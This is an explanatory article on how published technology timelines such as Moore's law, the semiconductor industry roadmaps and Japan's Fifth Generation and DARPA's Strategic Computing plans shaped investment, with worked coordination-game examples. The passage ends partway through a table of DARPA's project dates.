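# Technology roadmaps and AI timelines: how published schedules steer investment, and whether those who trust them misjudge progress

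## What a technology timeline is and how it can affect what it predicts

A technology timeline is a published schedule of expected progress in a technology. It can be a single date, such as the year a carmaker expects to sell a self-driving car, or a fifteen-year table of what chip factories must be able to do at each stage. Companies use timelines to decide when to build plants and order equipment, governments use them to set research budgets, and investors use them to choose whom to fund. People who work on AI often use "timelines" more narrowly, to mean forecasts of when there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work.

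Because people act on these schedules, publishing a date can change what happens. If enough companies believe that a new kind of chip will arrive in 2032, they may spend the money needed to have it ready by then. But their customers may also stop buying the current kind while they wait, leaving the chipmakers short of the cash they need to develop the new one. This effect of a published forecast on its own outcome is called reflexivity. It makes timelines hard to judge, since a prediction may have come true partly because somebody published it.

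### Four things a date can mean

The invented sentence "Chips with the new three-layer transistor will go into mass production in 2032" could mean at least four different things, depending on who wrote it.

| Kind of timeline | Who writes the sentence, and what they mean | What follows if 2032 passes without the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An analyst who puts the chance at 60% | Not much, from one miss, since the analyst allowed a 40% chance of it |
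| Target | A chief executive who has committed the company to the date, and privately puts the odds at one in three | The company failed to do what it undertook to do |
| Scenario | A planner at an electricity company, who wants to know how much power the factories would draw if the machines arrive by 2030 and chip sales keep growing | Nothing, unless the machines did arrive and sales did grow |
| Roadmap | An industry committee, at the end of a list: a new light source by 2029, a new insulating material by 2030, test equipment by 2031 | Either a step on the list came late or the list was incomplete, and engineers can check which |

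The sentence looks the same in all four rows. A newspaper that quotes the chief executive will probably print the date without the private odds, and an investor will then read a target as a forecast. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this confusion in business planning. It defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and goals as what one would like to happen, and says that companies too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. A target in the table's sense goes further than a goal, because somebody has promised to reach it.

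Scenarios can also be mistaken for forecasts. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate science panel, describes scenarios as plausible accounts of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions, and says they are neither predictions nor forecasts. Anyone who repeats a scenario's date without its assumptions turns it into a forecast that its planners never made. Treating a forecast as a scenario, however, is sometimes sensible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to use forecasts of AGI as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the RAND researchers think governments should prepare for early AGI in the same way.

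Roadmaps are the most elaborate of the four. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons and energy laboratory, describes how to make one. The procedure starts from a need, such as a car that uses less fuel, rather than a favourite solution, such as lighter materials. A team of experts then works out the critical requirements, sets performance targets with dates, lists the technologies that might meet each target, estimates when each could be ready, and recommends which to pursue. Where the uncertainty is high, the team may recommend several at once. A roadmap therefore contains both forecasts and targets. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* adds that a roadmap for a whole industry also includes a common path for research and development. A company that makes insulating materials can see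 from the roadmap what others will expect it to produce and by when, which may well be something that nobody yet knows how to make.

### Why companies need a common date

A common date matters most when one company's investment is worthless without another's. Suppose a new generation of chips needs three suppliers. One builds the machine that prints the circuit pattern, another makes the light-sensitive chemical that the machine exposes, and the third makes the equipment that checks the result. Each must pay 100 now to be ready in year two, and will earn 150 that year only if the other two are ready as well. A supplier that doesn't invest earns nothing.

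If p is the chance that both of the other suppliers will be ready, a supplier that invests expects to make 150p − 100, which is positive only when p is greater than two thirds. If the other two decide independently, and each is ready with probability q, then p = q², so q must exceed the square root of two thirds, or about 0.82. A supplier that thinks each partner is 80% likely to be ready should therefore stay out, because the chance that both will be ready is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives expected revenue of 96 against a cost of 100. The required probability rises with the number of partners. With ten, each would have to be about 96% likely to be ready.

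If all three suppliers invest, each makes 50, and any supplier that pulled out would give that up. If none invests, each makes nothing, and any supplier that went ahead alone would lose 100. Both outcomes are stable because no supplier gains by being the only one to change course. All three would prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second. The chemistry and machinery are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the suppliers believe about each other. If each starts out 85% confident that each of the others will invest, all three invest and their confidence turns out to be justified. At 75%, none invests, and their doubts turn out to be justified too.

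A credible public date can move the suppliers from the second outcome to the first. Suppose a trade association announces that the new generation will start in year two. Even if the announcement contains no new information about the technology, it works if each supplier expects the others to act on it. It therefore has to be public, because a supplier that reads the same date in a confidential consultant's report learns nothing about what its partners intend. The date also settles which year to aim for. Having everyone ready in year three might be just as stable as having everyone ready in year two, so without a shared date, three willing suppliers could prepare for different years, leaving one with idle equipment while the others are still designing theirs.

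An announcement can change what people try to do, but it can't make the insulating material work. This limit matters for several of the more ambitious timelines. Suppose each supplier that invests has only an 80% chance of getting its product to work on time. Then p is 0.64 even if everyone is certain that everyone will invest, and a supplier with no doubts about its own product still expects to lose 4.

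The historian Cyrus Mody, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, describes the real chip industry much as in the example. A change to any one manufacturing step affects the firms that supply the steps before and after it, and those firms cannot fully see each other's plans, so they need a shared target. In Mody's account, even chief executives feel bound by the schedule because they believe their collaborators and competitors do. Noam, in *Moore's Law at risk from industry of delay*, likewise describes a decentralised industry that plans by a timeline everyone understands. The schedule in both accounts is Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip will double every year or two. Mollick (2006) notes that it is widely regarded as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mody and Noam explain how a shared date could speed up chip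 development, but how much it did so is a separate and harder question.

### From belief to obligation

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) introduced the phrase with a story about an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors come to withdraw their money, and the queue alarms others, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour becomes true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return.

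The bank's depositors face the same kind of choice as the three suppliers. Each does best to do what the others do, whether that is leaving their money in or withdrawing it. The rumour leads depositors to the bad outcome, whereas the trade association's date led the suppliers to the good one. Merton's definition doesn't quite fit the suppliers, though, because it requires the belief to be false at the start, as the rumour was. "All three will be ready in year two" is neither true nor false before the suppliers have decided. For technology, it is more useful to call a forecast self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it. The word "partly" is needed because a chip depends on physics as well as on confidence. Belief affects the outcome less for a chip than for the bank but more than for the comet, and much of the disagreement over particular timelines is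 about how large that effect is.

Merton also warns that when a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true, the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right all along. He calls the result a "reign of error". The rumour-monger in the story could accurately say that the bank failed as predicted. Similarly, a company that publishes a date, persuades its suppliers to invest in meeting it and then meets it has not shown that it understood the technology better than its critics did.

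A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, if people hear it and change their behaviour. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. A forecast of a chip shortage in 2032, for example, might lead manufacturers to build enough factories to avoid one. Such a self-defeating forecast may do a lot of good, even though it would later be scored as wrong.

Merton's depositors have no obligation to whoever started the rumour, but other people will hold engineers to a date they announce. The central claim of Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements as a technology develops. Van Lente later developed the idea with Arie Rip, using the case of membrane technology, the fine filtering of liquids and gases. In rough outline, somebody first makes a vague promise that membranes will be an important field. If the promise is believable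 and bears on a problem that people already care about, money becomes available and other researchers take an interest. Competitors notice too. At conferences, engineers ask what Shell is planning and how far the Japanese programmes have got, and nobody wants to be left behind. Each new entrant then counts as evidence that the field is real. (One interviewee took the field more seriously partly because a university researcher was writing its history.) Meanwhile, the vague promise has become a set of funded projects with specifications, and the people who made it have to deliver. On this view, society lets engineers choose which promises to pursue and blames them if nothing comes of it.

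Suppose each supplier in the example has publicly promised to be ready, and breaking that promise costs it 40 in penalties and reputation. Investing is then the better choice whenever 150p − 100 is greater than −40, or p is above 0.4. Each partner now needs to be only about 63% likely to be ready, down from 82%, so the promise makes the good outcome much easier to reach. But if the penalty rises to 120, every supplier will invest whatever it thinks of the others' chances, because losing 100 on a useless product is better than losing 120 for breaking its promise. The suppliers would keep spending even if all of them privately knew that the chemical would never work.

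### How a timeline can do damage

Besides encouraging spending on a hopeless project, a shared date can pull money towards one approach and away from its rivals. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that many organisations used the American chip industry's 1992 roadmap to set their development plans and rank their investments. The roadmap covered only mainstream silicon technology, which was a reasonable scope but left out laboratories working on other materials. A shared date can also cause duplicate building. The three suppliers gained from moving together because each needed the others, but if five companies read the same demand forecast and each builds a factory big enough to meet all of it, they will have five times the capacity needed. Garcia and Bray present roadmaps as a partial cure for this in research, since companies that plan together need not all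 fund the same work, but a growth forecast alone doesn't divide the work between companies. Forecasts can also delay purchases, since a buyer who expects a machine twice as fast next year has a good reason to wait. Developers may hold back as well. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that broad promises influenced policy debates while companies hesitated to invest, because nobody had spelled out what customers would eventually want. All of these effects get worse if the forecasters share the same blind spots. Sarma and colleagues raise that worry about AGI, where forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives and so may all be wrong in the same direction.

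### Three questions to ask of any timeline

Was the timeline accurate? Did it change what people did? And was the change worth its cost?

How to judge a timeline's accuracy depends on which of the four kinds it is, so the original wording matters, including any probability or condition that later retellings dropped. It is unfair to call a scenario wrong if its assumptions never held. A forecast that missed is still wrong, even if people later call it a target.

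Measuring a timeline's effect on behaviour requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without it. If the three suppliers had already signed contracts with one another, the trade association's date was accurate but did not change what they did. Budgets, orders and hiring plans that cite the date are better evidence of an effect than its accuracy is.

Whether the date was worthwhile is the hardest of the three questions to settle. In the example, the suppliers spend 300 between them and earn 450, a gain of 150. If they would otherwise have stayed out for good, the whole gain is due to the date. If they would have coordinated a year later without any announcement, the date only brought the gain forward by a year. The assessment also has to include what the 300 could have achieved elsewhere. A target that everyone misses by a year can still be well worthwhile if the product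 would never have existed without it. But if the money came out of a better approach that then had to wait another decade, the date can fail to be worthwhile even when the whole industry meets it exactly.

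## Moore's law and the semiconductor industry's roadmaps

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the components business. Integrated circuits, or chips, which carry many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old. They cost more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and the military was the main customer. Moore wanted to tell readers that chips would become the cheaper option.

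Other people's forecasts were not much help. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 panel at which one executive predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a single silicon wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry's annual output would fit on 3,000 wafers and cost $30,000 to make. Moore had admired the first forecast, which proved far too low, and had thought the second ridiculous, but it came true.

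### The cost curve of 1965 and the revision of 1975

Moore's argument was about cost. Packaging a chip cost about the same however many components it had, so adding components lowered the packaging cost per component. But a bigger circuit was more likely to contain a defect, and then the manufacturer had to throw it away. A simple model (not Moore's) shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each attempt at a chip costs $10, and the share of chips that work falls with the number of components n as e^(−n/50). Each working component then costs 10 / (n × e^(−n/50)) dollars, which is lowest when n is 50. A component costs $1.22 on a chip with 10 components, 54 cents on a chip with 50, and 74 cents on a chip with 100. If better manufacturing halves the defect rate, the 50 in the formula becomes 100, and the lowest cost per component falls to 27 cents, on a chip with 100 components.

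Moore drew curves of this shape for successive years and followed their lowest points. The series started with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a chip of about sixty components, which Fairchild had in the laboratory but not yet on sale. The number of components had doubled roughly every year. Moore extended the line for another decade, which gave about 65,000 components by 1975. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) points out that this first version did not depend on making components smaller. Moore thought that existing techniques could produce the 65,000-component circuit, on a chip that might take up a whole wafer.

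By 1975 real chips were close to the line, but manufacturers had reached it in a different way. Moore calculated that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960, or 16 doublings. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32 and larger chips for a factor of 20, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100, nearly 7 of the 16 doublings, to cleverness, mostly in removing wasted space between components.

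Moore thought this source of growth was almost used up. Intel, which he and Robert Noyce had founded in 1968, was developing a memory chip made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), whose working parts already sat as close together as possible. Further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines alone, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two. But Intel had three sizes of CCD memory on the way, each larger than the last, and he believed they would keep the annual doubling going for about five more years.

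The CCD memories failed badly. Stray radiation from the packaging material could wipe out several bits at a time, and Intel introduced only one such product. Growth slowed immediately. Moore had predicted the new rate correctly but got the date wrong because he had inside information about the CCD project. "I knew too much," he says in the 2006 account. An outsider unaware of the project might have predicted the date more accurately.

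### One law or several

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks accurate largely because people kept restating it. In 1965 it concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips on sale, and he left a gap from 1965 to 1968 because no product in those years came close to what was possible. Noyce reused the graph without that qualification in two widely read articles in 1977, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Later versions tracked DRAM memory chips, and then either the number of transistors in microprocessors or their speed.

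The doubling time changed as well. Mollick found nobody who could trace the popular figure of 18 months to its source. Flamm links it to DRAM, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 forecast | 12 months | 1,024 times |
| The popular version | 18 months | About 100 times |
| Moore's 1975 forecast, after the change of pace | 24 months | 32 times |
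| Mollick's measurement of DRAM density, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | About 25 times |

After ten years, the fastest version of Moore's law is ahead of the slowest by a factor of about forty, so anyone who says the law held for decades has to specify which version they mean. Mollick's criticism applies much less to the law as a target, since companies can aim at whichever version is current.

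Moore may have meant his law as a target all along. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed it as a tool for driving new products, selling Fairchild's and later Intel's chips, and beating other chipmakers. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his close associates promoted the law throughout the industry. Moore told Mollick, however, that in 1975 he doubted anybody was planning a business around the forecast. Both accounts could be true if the forecast came first and its uses later, but Lécuyer argues that Moore "designed" the law for those uses.

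In IEEE Spectrum, Mody describes a dispute over whether people control the pace at all. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, holds that the pace is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, which the industry's leading institutions have in effect passed because a common schedule is useful. Mody himself compares it to the law of supply and demand, which depends on scarcity but also on how people behave, and a central bank can change that behaviour with an announcement.

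Part of this dispute can be tested, because if Kelly is right, a deliberate attempt to change the pace should fail. The American chip industry made such an attempt in the 1990s.

### How the roadmaps worked

In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over most of the DRAM market. The US Defense Science Board called the decline of American chipmakers a matter of national security, and in 1987 the government agreed to pay half the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies. Gargini, who worked at Intel in those years, writes in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) that no member wanted to hand over its secrets, and that it took about three years to redirect the money towards better manufacturing equipment.

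In April 1991 a government advisory committee brought nearly 100 people together to ask whether American companies could print circuits with 0.12-micron features by 2000, about one generation earlier than the industry had forecast. Spencer and Seidel recall a general sense afterwards that the industry could speed up, and some doubt about whether doing so would be worth the money. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over the work, with Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days and agreed on the first national roadmap, which set out requirements for the next 15 years. The association revised it in 1994 and 1997, then invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the international editions continued until 2015.

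The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), usually called the ITRS, is a good example of the method. A central committee first filled in a table of headline requirements, with years across the top. The most important row gave the technology node, meaning the generation of manufacturing. The committee measured a node by its half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a DRAM chip's wiring. Each full node shrinks the half-pitch to about 0.7 of the previous one, so a component takes up half the area. The 2001 table put the 130-nanometre node in 2001, 90 in 2004, 65 in 2007, and so on to 22 in 2016. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

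Twelve international working groups then worked out the requirements for each node in their specialities, such as printing the circuit pattern, wiring, testing and packaging. Regional groups, with 839 volunteer experts in total, supplied the material. The editors linked the groups' tables to the headline table, so if the committee brought a node forward by a year, the matching requirements moved forward too unless a group objected.

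Each requirement also had a colour. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of a solution fit for manufacturing. The industry called the columns containing red the "Red Brick Wall", where progress would stop without a breakthrough. The 1999 edition had put the wall at 2005. Two years later the committee thought the industry could hit it in 2003, because companies were reaching each node sooner than planned.

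These tables mixed forecasts with targets. The committee called its dates "best current estimates", but it based the headline rows partly on the business case for keeping up the historical pace, to offset the working groups' caution. Spencer and Seidel describe a similar case in 1994. Many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years, but they could not agree on a slower rate, so the roadmap kept the old one. Readers treated every number as a safe prediction, whatever its colour, and the ITRS editors told them this was a mistake. Even white cells described only the leading manufacturers. A node counted as being in production once one company was shipping 10,000 chips a month and a second had followed within three months, when most of the world's factories were still using older equipment.

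### Did the roadmap speed up the chips?

In 1992, under a new chief executive, William Spencer, SEMATECH set out to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 national roadmap still had three-year gaps, with 350 nanometres in 1995 and 250 in 1998, but the 250-nanometre node arrived in 1997. The next two nodes came in 1999 and 2001, so the industry had moved to a two-year cycle. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, concludes that the roadmap appears to have changed the tempo of innovation.

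Companies treated the date in the 1994 roadmap as one to beat, not just one to meet, and it proved wrong. The ITRS editors describe this habit and complain that it quickly made their tables obsolete. Moore, speaking from Intel's perspective, likewise says that once everyone recognised that a new generation came every three years, companies began to move every two to get ahead of the competition. On this account, the forecast became wrong because companies reacted to it. SEMATECH's two-year goal may have mattered more than the published table, since it gave equipment makers a reason to believe their customers would want the next machines early.

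Meanwhile, Korean companies had become major producers and Taiwanese companies were catching up. Flamm names both as reasons why American firms would have hurried anyway. Intel had also decided in 1989, three years before SEMATECH's new plan, to move to a two-year cycle. It saved a year per generation by having its factories copy each new process exactly as the development team had left it. Gargini says Intel was four years behind the Japanese at the time. If they had kept to three-year cycles, Intel would have gained a year on them per generation and caught up in 1997. Yet Gargini says that it trailed in manufacturing technology throughout the 1990s, which suggests that the leaders sped up as well. It is hard to say whether they did so because of Intel, the Koreans or the roadmap.

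Competition kept the semiconductor industry on schedule even before it had a roadmap. In the early 1980s most American companies ran into trouble with the 64-kilobit generation of DRAM. Mollick argues that a few years earlier this would have delayed the whole generation, but Japanese companies released their chips on time, almost two years ahead of most American rivals, and took the market.

Flamm's strongest evidence that the change of pace mattered economically comes from prices. The table shows average yearly price changes adjusted for quality, so a chip that does twice as much for the same money counts as having halved in price.

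| Product | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Light-emitting and light-sensing devices | +3% | −10% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |

At the earlier rate of decline, DRAM that cost $1,000 would cost about $720 after four years, and at the later rate about $47. Most of that difference comes from the choice of years, because a surge in demand for personal computers held memory prices up in the early 1990s. Over the whole period from 1991 to 1999, DRAM prices fell by 34.5% a year, not far above the roughly 30% that Flamm gives for 1974 to 1995. They had fallen by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, when new nodes came every three years and there was no national roadmap.

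The bottom rows of the table also indicate that something besides faster nodes was pushing prices down across the industry. Diodes and power transistors do not need the newest node, yet their price trends still swung downwards by 9 to 13 percentage points a year. Weaker demand and tougher competition are the obvious candidates.

Flamm's 2004 paper isolates the effect better. A component's cost is the processing cost per unit area of silicon, times the chip's area, divided by the number of components on the chip. Processing costs per unit area had stayed roughly constant. With each node, the number of components quadrupled, while clever design kept the chip to about 1.4 times its previous area. The cost of a component therefore fell to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous level. With three years between nodes, that is a fall of 30% a year, which matches the historical record for DRAM. With two years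 between nodes, it is 41% a year.

Moving from three-year to two-year nodes could explain annual price falls increasing from about 30% to about 41%, but not the falls of more than 60% that Flamm's quarterly data show for both DRAM and microprocessors in the late 1990s. Flamm attributed the rest to temporary causes such as the demand cycle, competition and shorter product lives, and correctly expected that such rapid falls would not last. The 2009 paper gives a more direct estimate for microprocessors. About half of the price fall came from cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half came from the faster introduction of new nodes, which is 8% to 17% of the total. Flamm considers this an underestimate because it leaves out the speed gains from smaller transistors.

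Even this is an estimate of the effect of the faster nodes, and the roadmap deserves only part of the credit for them. Flamm concedes that it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating the work from the effect of announcing it. There was no chip industry without a roadmap to use as a comparison. The most reasonable reading is that the roadmap helped bring about a real but moderate acceleration that competition was already encouraging. Both explanations count against Kelly's view, since competition between companies is human behaviour, as planning is.

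### Why nobody could slow down

Introducing nodes faster was expensive, and chipmakers repeatedly asked for a return to the three-year cycle so that they could earn more from each generation of equipment. The 1999 roadmap scheduled that return, but companies ignored it and brought out the 130-nanometre node in 2001. Later editions also showed three-year gaps in the later years they covered. Flamm reports that, as of 2009, the calls for a slower cycle had gone mostly unanswered.

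Suppose, for example, that two chipmakers earn 60 a year each if both bring out a new node every three years, and 50 each if both do so every two years, because they spend more on factories. If only one speeds up, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each therefore earns more by going fast, whether its rival is slow (80 instead of 60) or fast (50 instead of 20), so both go fast and earn 50 instead of 60. A believable date was enough to guide the suppliers because they needed one another's products and wanted to be ready at the same time. A later date in a roadmap would not slow these chipmakers, because each still gains by getting ahead of the other.

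A binding agreement could have slowed chipmakers, but competitors who agree to release new products more slowly look like a cartel. Even an agreement to go faster might have attracted attention, because Flamm observes that antitrust authorities would normally be suspicious of rivals that coordinate when they introduce new technology. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered American research consortia, including SEMATECH, which ran the roadmap, a partial exemption from antitrust law. Flamm thinks the law was probably important in making the roadmap process possible.

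Whether the extra speed was worth its cost depends on whose costs and gains one counts. Running the roadmap itself cost about $1 million a year, which is trivial for an industry of this size. Gargini puts the cost of a fully equipped plant at $600 million to $800 million in the 1990s and more than $2 billion by 2003. Larger wafers caused much of this increase, so faster nodes were only partly to blame. Companies with revenue of around $1 billion could no longer afford a plant, and many handed their manufacturing to specialist contractors, known as foundries. Buyers did very well, and economists whom Flamm cites say cheaper computers played a major part in American productivity growth in the late 1990s. The doubters of 1991 may well have been right about the chipmakers' profits but wrong about the economy as a whole.

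### When it pays to wait

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that a firm expecting a better machine soon may be wise to delay buying, even if today's machine is better than the one it has. In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, applied the idea to long computations.

Suppose a calculation would take 60 months on the best computer available now, and computer speed doubles every 18 months. If researchers wait s months and then buy the best machine on sale, they finish after s + 60 × 2^(−s/18) months. Starting at once takes 60 months, and waiting a year reduces the total to about 50. Waiting 22 months reduces it to about 48, because the new machine is 2.3 times as fast and needs only 26 months. Waiting longer than that increases the total, which reaches 51 months with a wait of 36.

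The best time to start a long computation is when waiting another month for faster computers would shorten the run by one month. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, that happens when the run would take 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. Shorter runs should start immediately, and they include nearly everything people do with computers.

The result depends heavily on the schedule being right. If speed doubles only every 36 months, the best plan for the 60-month job is to wait seven or eight months, which saves about two weeks. Researchers who trusted the 18-month figure and waited 22 months would finish after 61 months, later than if they had started immediately. The calculation also assumes that researchers buy only once and learn nothing useful from early results.

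Customers who waited for lower prices did not leave chipmakers short of money for the next generation of chips, even when prices were falling fastest. Someone who put off buying $1,000 of memory for a year in the late 1990s would have saved about $535, but anyone who could earn more than that by using the memory during that year was better off buying it immediately. Moore's figures show the industry's revenue rising and falling while the number of transistors it shipped rose steadily. Waiting may have moved some purchases from one year to another, but those figures show no sign that it reduced the total.

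### The slowdown and the end of the international roadmap

Processor speed stalled first. Smaller transistors switch faster, but running them faster produces more heat. Around 2003 Intel's Prescott processor reached the practical limit, at 115 to 130 watts, and Gargini writes that chipmakers have since been unable to take processors beyond 5 or 6 billion cycles a second. From 2005 they put several slower processors on each chip instead. This helps only programs that can divide their work among the processors. For other programs, the calculation that favored waiting for faster processors no longer works.

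The roadmap helped component counts keep growing. By the early 2000s the insulating layer inside a transistor was only a few molecules thick, and current leaked through it. In 2001 the ITRS working groups expected low-power chips to need a new insulating material by around 2005, and thought manufacturers might adopt new transistor shapes, including the FinFET, by about 2007. Gargini dates the new material's arrival in factories to 2007 and the FinFET's to 2011, about two and four years late respectively. He credits the roadmap with organising the research behind both, which is plausible, but as a roadmap chairman he is hardly a neutral judge. SEMATECH refused to build the prototypes, and the Belgian research centre IMEC built them.

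The roadmap lost its central place partly because the industry had changed. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm now designed their own chips and paid foundries to make them, so the needs of a phone or a data centre mattered more than further shrinking the wiring in DRAM chips. Some people in the industry felt they no longer needed the ITRS. In 2016 the engineering society IEEE, with Japanese and European partners, replaced it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. The new roadmap still covers the next 15 years, but it starts from whole systems and works back to the devices they require. Intel's position was also changing. Lécuyer argues that managing the roadmaps had helped the company dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

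Node names, meanwhile, no longer correspond to any physical measurement. Companies advertise 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, but Gargini writes that by the half-pitch definition the industry adopted in 1994, the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nanometres, with 10 due in 2025 and 8 around the end of the decade. Going from 12 to 8 is roughly one full node and would take about seven years, compared with two in the late 1990s. Half-pitch understates recent progress, however, because manufacturers now also increase density by stacking transistors and whole chips, and increase speed by specialising processors for particular tasks, such as training AI models.

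The new roadmap's main change for the mid-2020s was another transistor shape, the nanosheet. The ITRS had anticipated it in 2013, and Gargini expected it in factories in 2024 or 2025. TSMC, the largest foundry, started volume production of its first nanosheet chips at the end of 2025 and sells the process as "2 nanometre". Customers in 2026 plan around dates like this, which each manufacturer sets for its own factories.

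## Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing plan

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) opened ICOT, a research institute in Tokyo, and gave it ten years to build a new kind of computer. Engineers had counted four generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense chips. The fifth was meant to reason and to let people talk to it in ordinary language. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the American response, Japan's wish for machine translation was a large part of the motive.

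The schedule had three stages: three years for basic tools, four for the main subsystems and three for a working prototype. ICOT's researchers chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Chie's grandparent, the computer matches the question to the rule and the rule to the facts. Each match is one logical inference. Workstations of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion.

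That is an improvement of between a thousand and ten thousand times. Even the popular version of Moore's law implied only about a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so ICOT planned to get the remaining factor of ten to a hundred from parallel computing, in which many processors work on one problem at once. Logic programs looked suitable because a machine can follow several rules at the same time.

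By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. The machines reached a peak speed of a little over 100 million inferences a second, at the bottom of the target range. The project had cost ¥54 billion, more than $400 million at the exchange rates of the time.

The timeline was therefore roughly accurate on its main number, inferences per second. But the machines could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and faster inference does not help a program that lacks the right rules. In 1992, a panel of American specialists led by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of rule-based AI, visited Japan. The panel credited ICOT with real advances in parallel computing but found that it had done little for practical AI. Japanese manufacturers had little use for the hardware because ordinary workstations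 had improved so quickly, and MITI offered the software free to anyone.

### How the announcement moved money abroad

Britain and the United States responded to Japan's project before it had produced results. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, a five-year research effort that cost about £350 million, of which the government paid a little over half. American computer and chip companies formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning Americans that Japan could take the lead in computing.

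The largest American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, already believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress and that DARPA should develop them together. The Reagan administration was also raising military spending. Roland and Shiman treat the Japanese project as an important cause, though one of several. Many members of Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet threat, and computer scientists used it to get more money. Jack Schwartz, who later ran the same DARPA office, thought the agency had sold its programme to Congress in a state of hysteria over Japan.

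The Japanese timeline therefore probably did more to enlarge the American budget than to determine what the money was for. It could have this effect without being accurate, as long as it was believable in 1983, when Congress was deciding how much to spend.

### DARPA's interlocking dates

Kahn wanted to support the underlying technology and see what uses came of it. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture, with dates attached. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a new recruit, the chip designer Lynn Conway, rewrite the proposal around military uses. Kahn disliked the result but agreed to supply the timelines on condition that the document named no author.

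Kahn got the dates by asking specialists around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Most belonged to the research community that DARPA already funded, so they had a stake in the answer. Clinton Kelly, the programme manager, thought the researchers' estimates for the vision software were far too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them", as he told Roland and Shiman. The researchers objected, and the two sides replaced the forecasts with negotiated target dates, which Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers too hard.

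DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, published on 28 October 1983, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, with $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985, $150 million in 1986 and the later amounts left open. The plan centred on three demonstration projects: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders plan battles. Each project needed certain abilities by certain dates, and those abilities required computers of a certain speed.

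| Project | Example of an ability it needed | Due (fiscal year) | Estimated computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 1992 | 1 trillion operations a second |
| Pilot's Associate | Recognition of 200 spoken words from any speaker, in severe noise | 1989 | 40 million instructions a second for a first cockpit demonstration |
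| Battle management | Recognition of 10,000 spoken words from any speaker, in moderate noise | 1992 | About 20 billion instructions a second |

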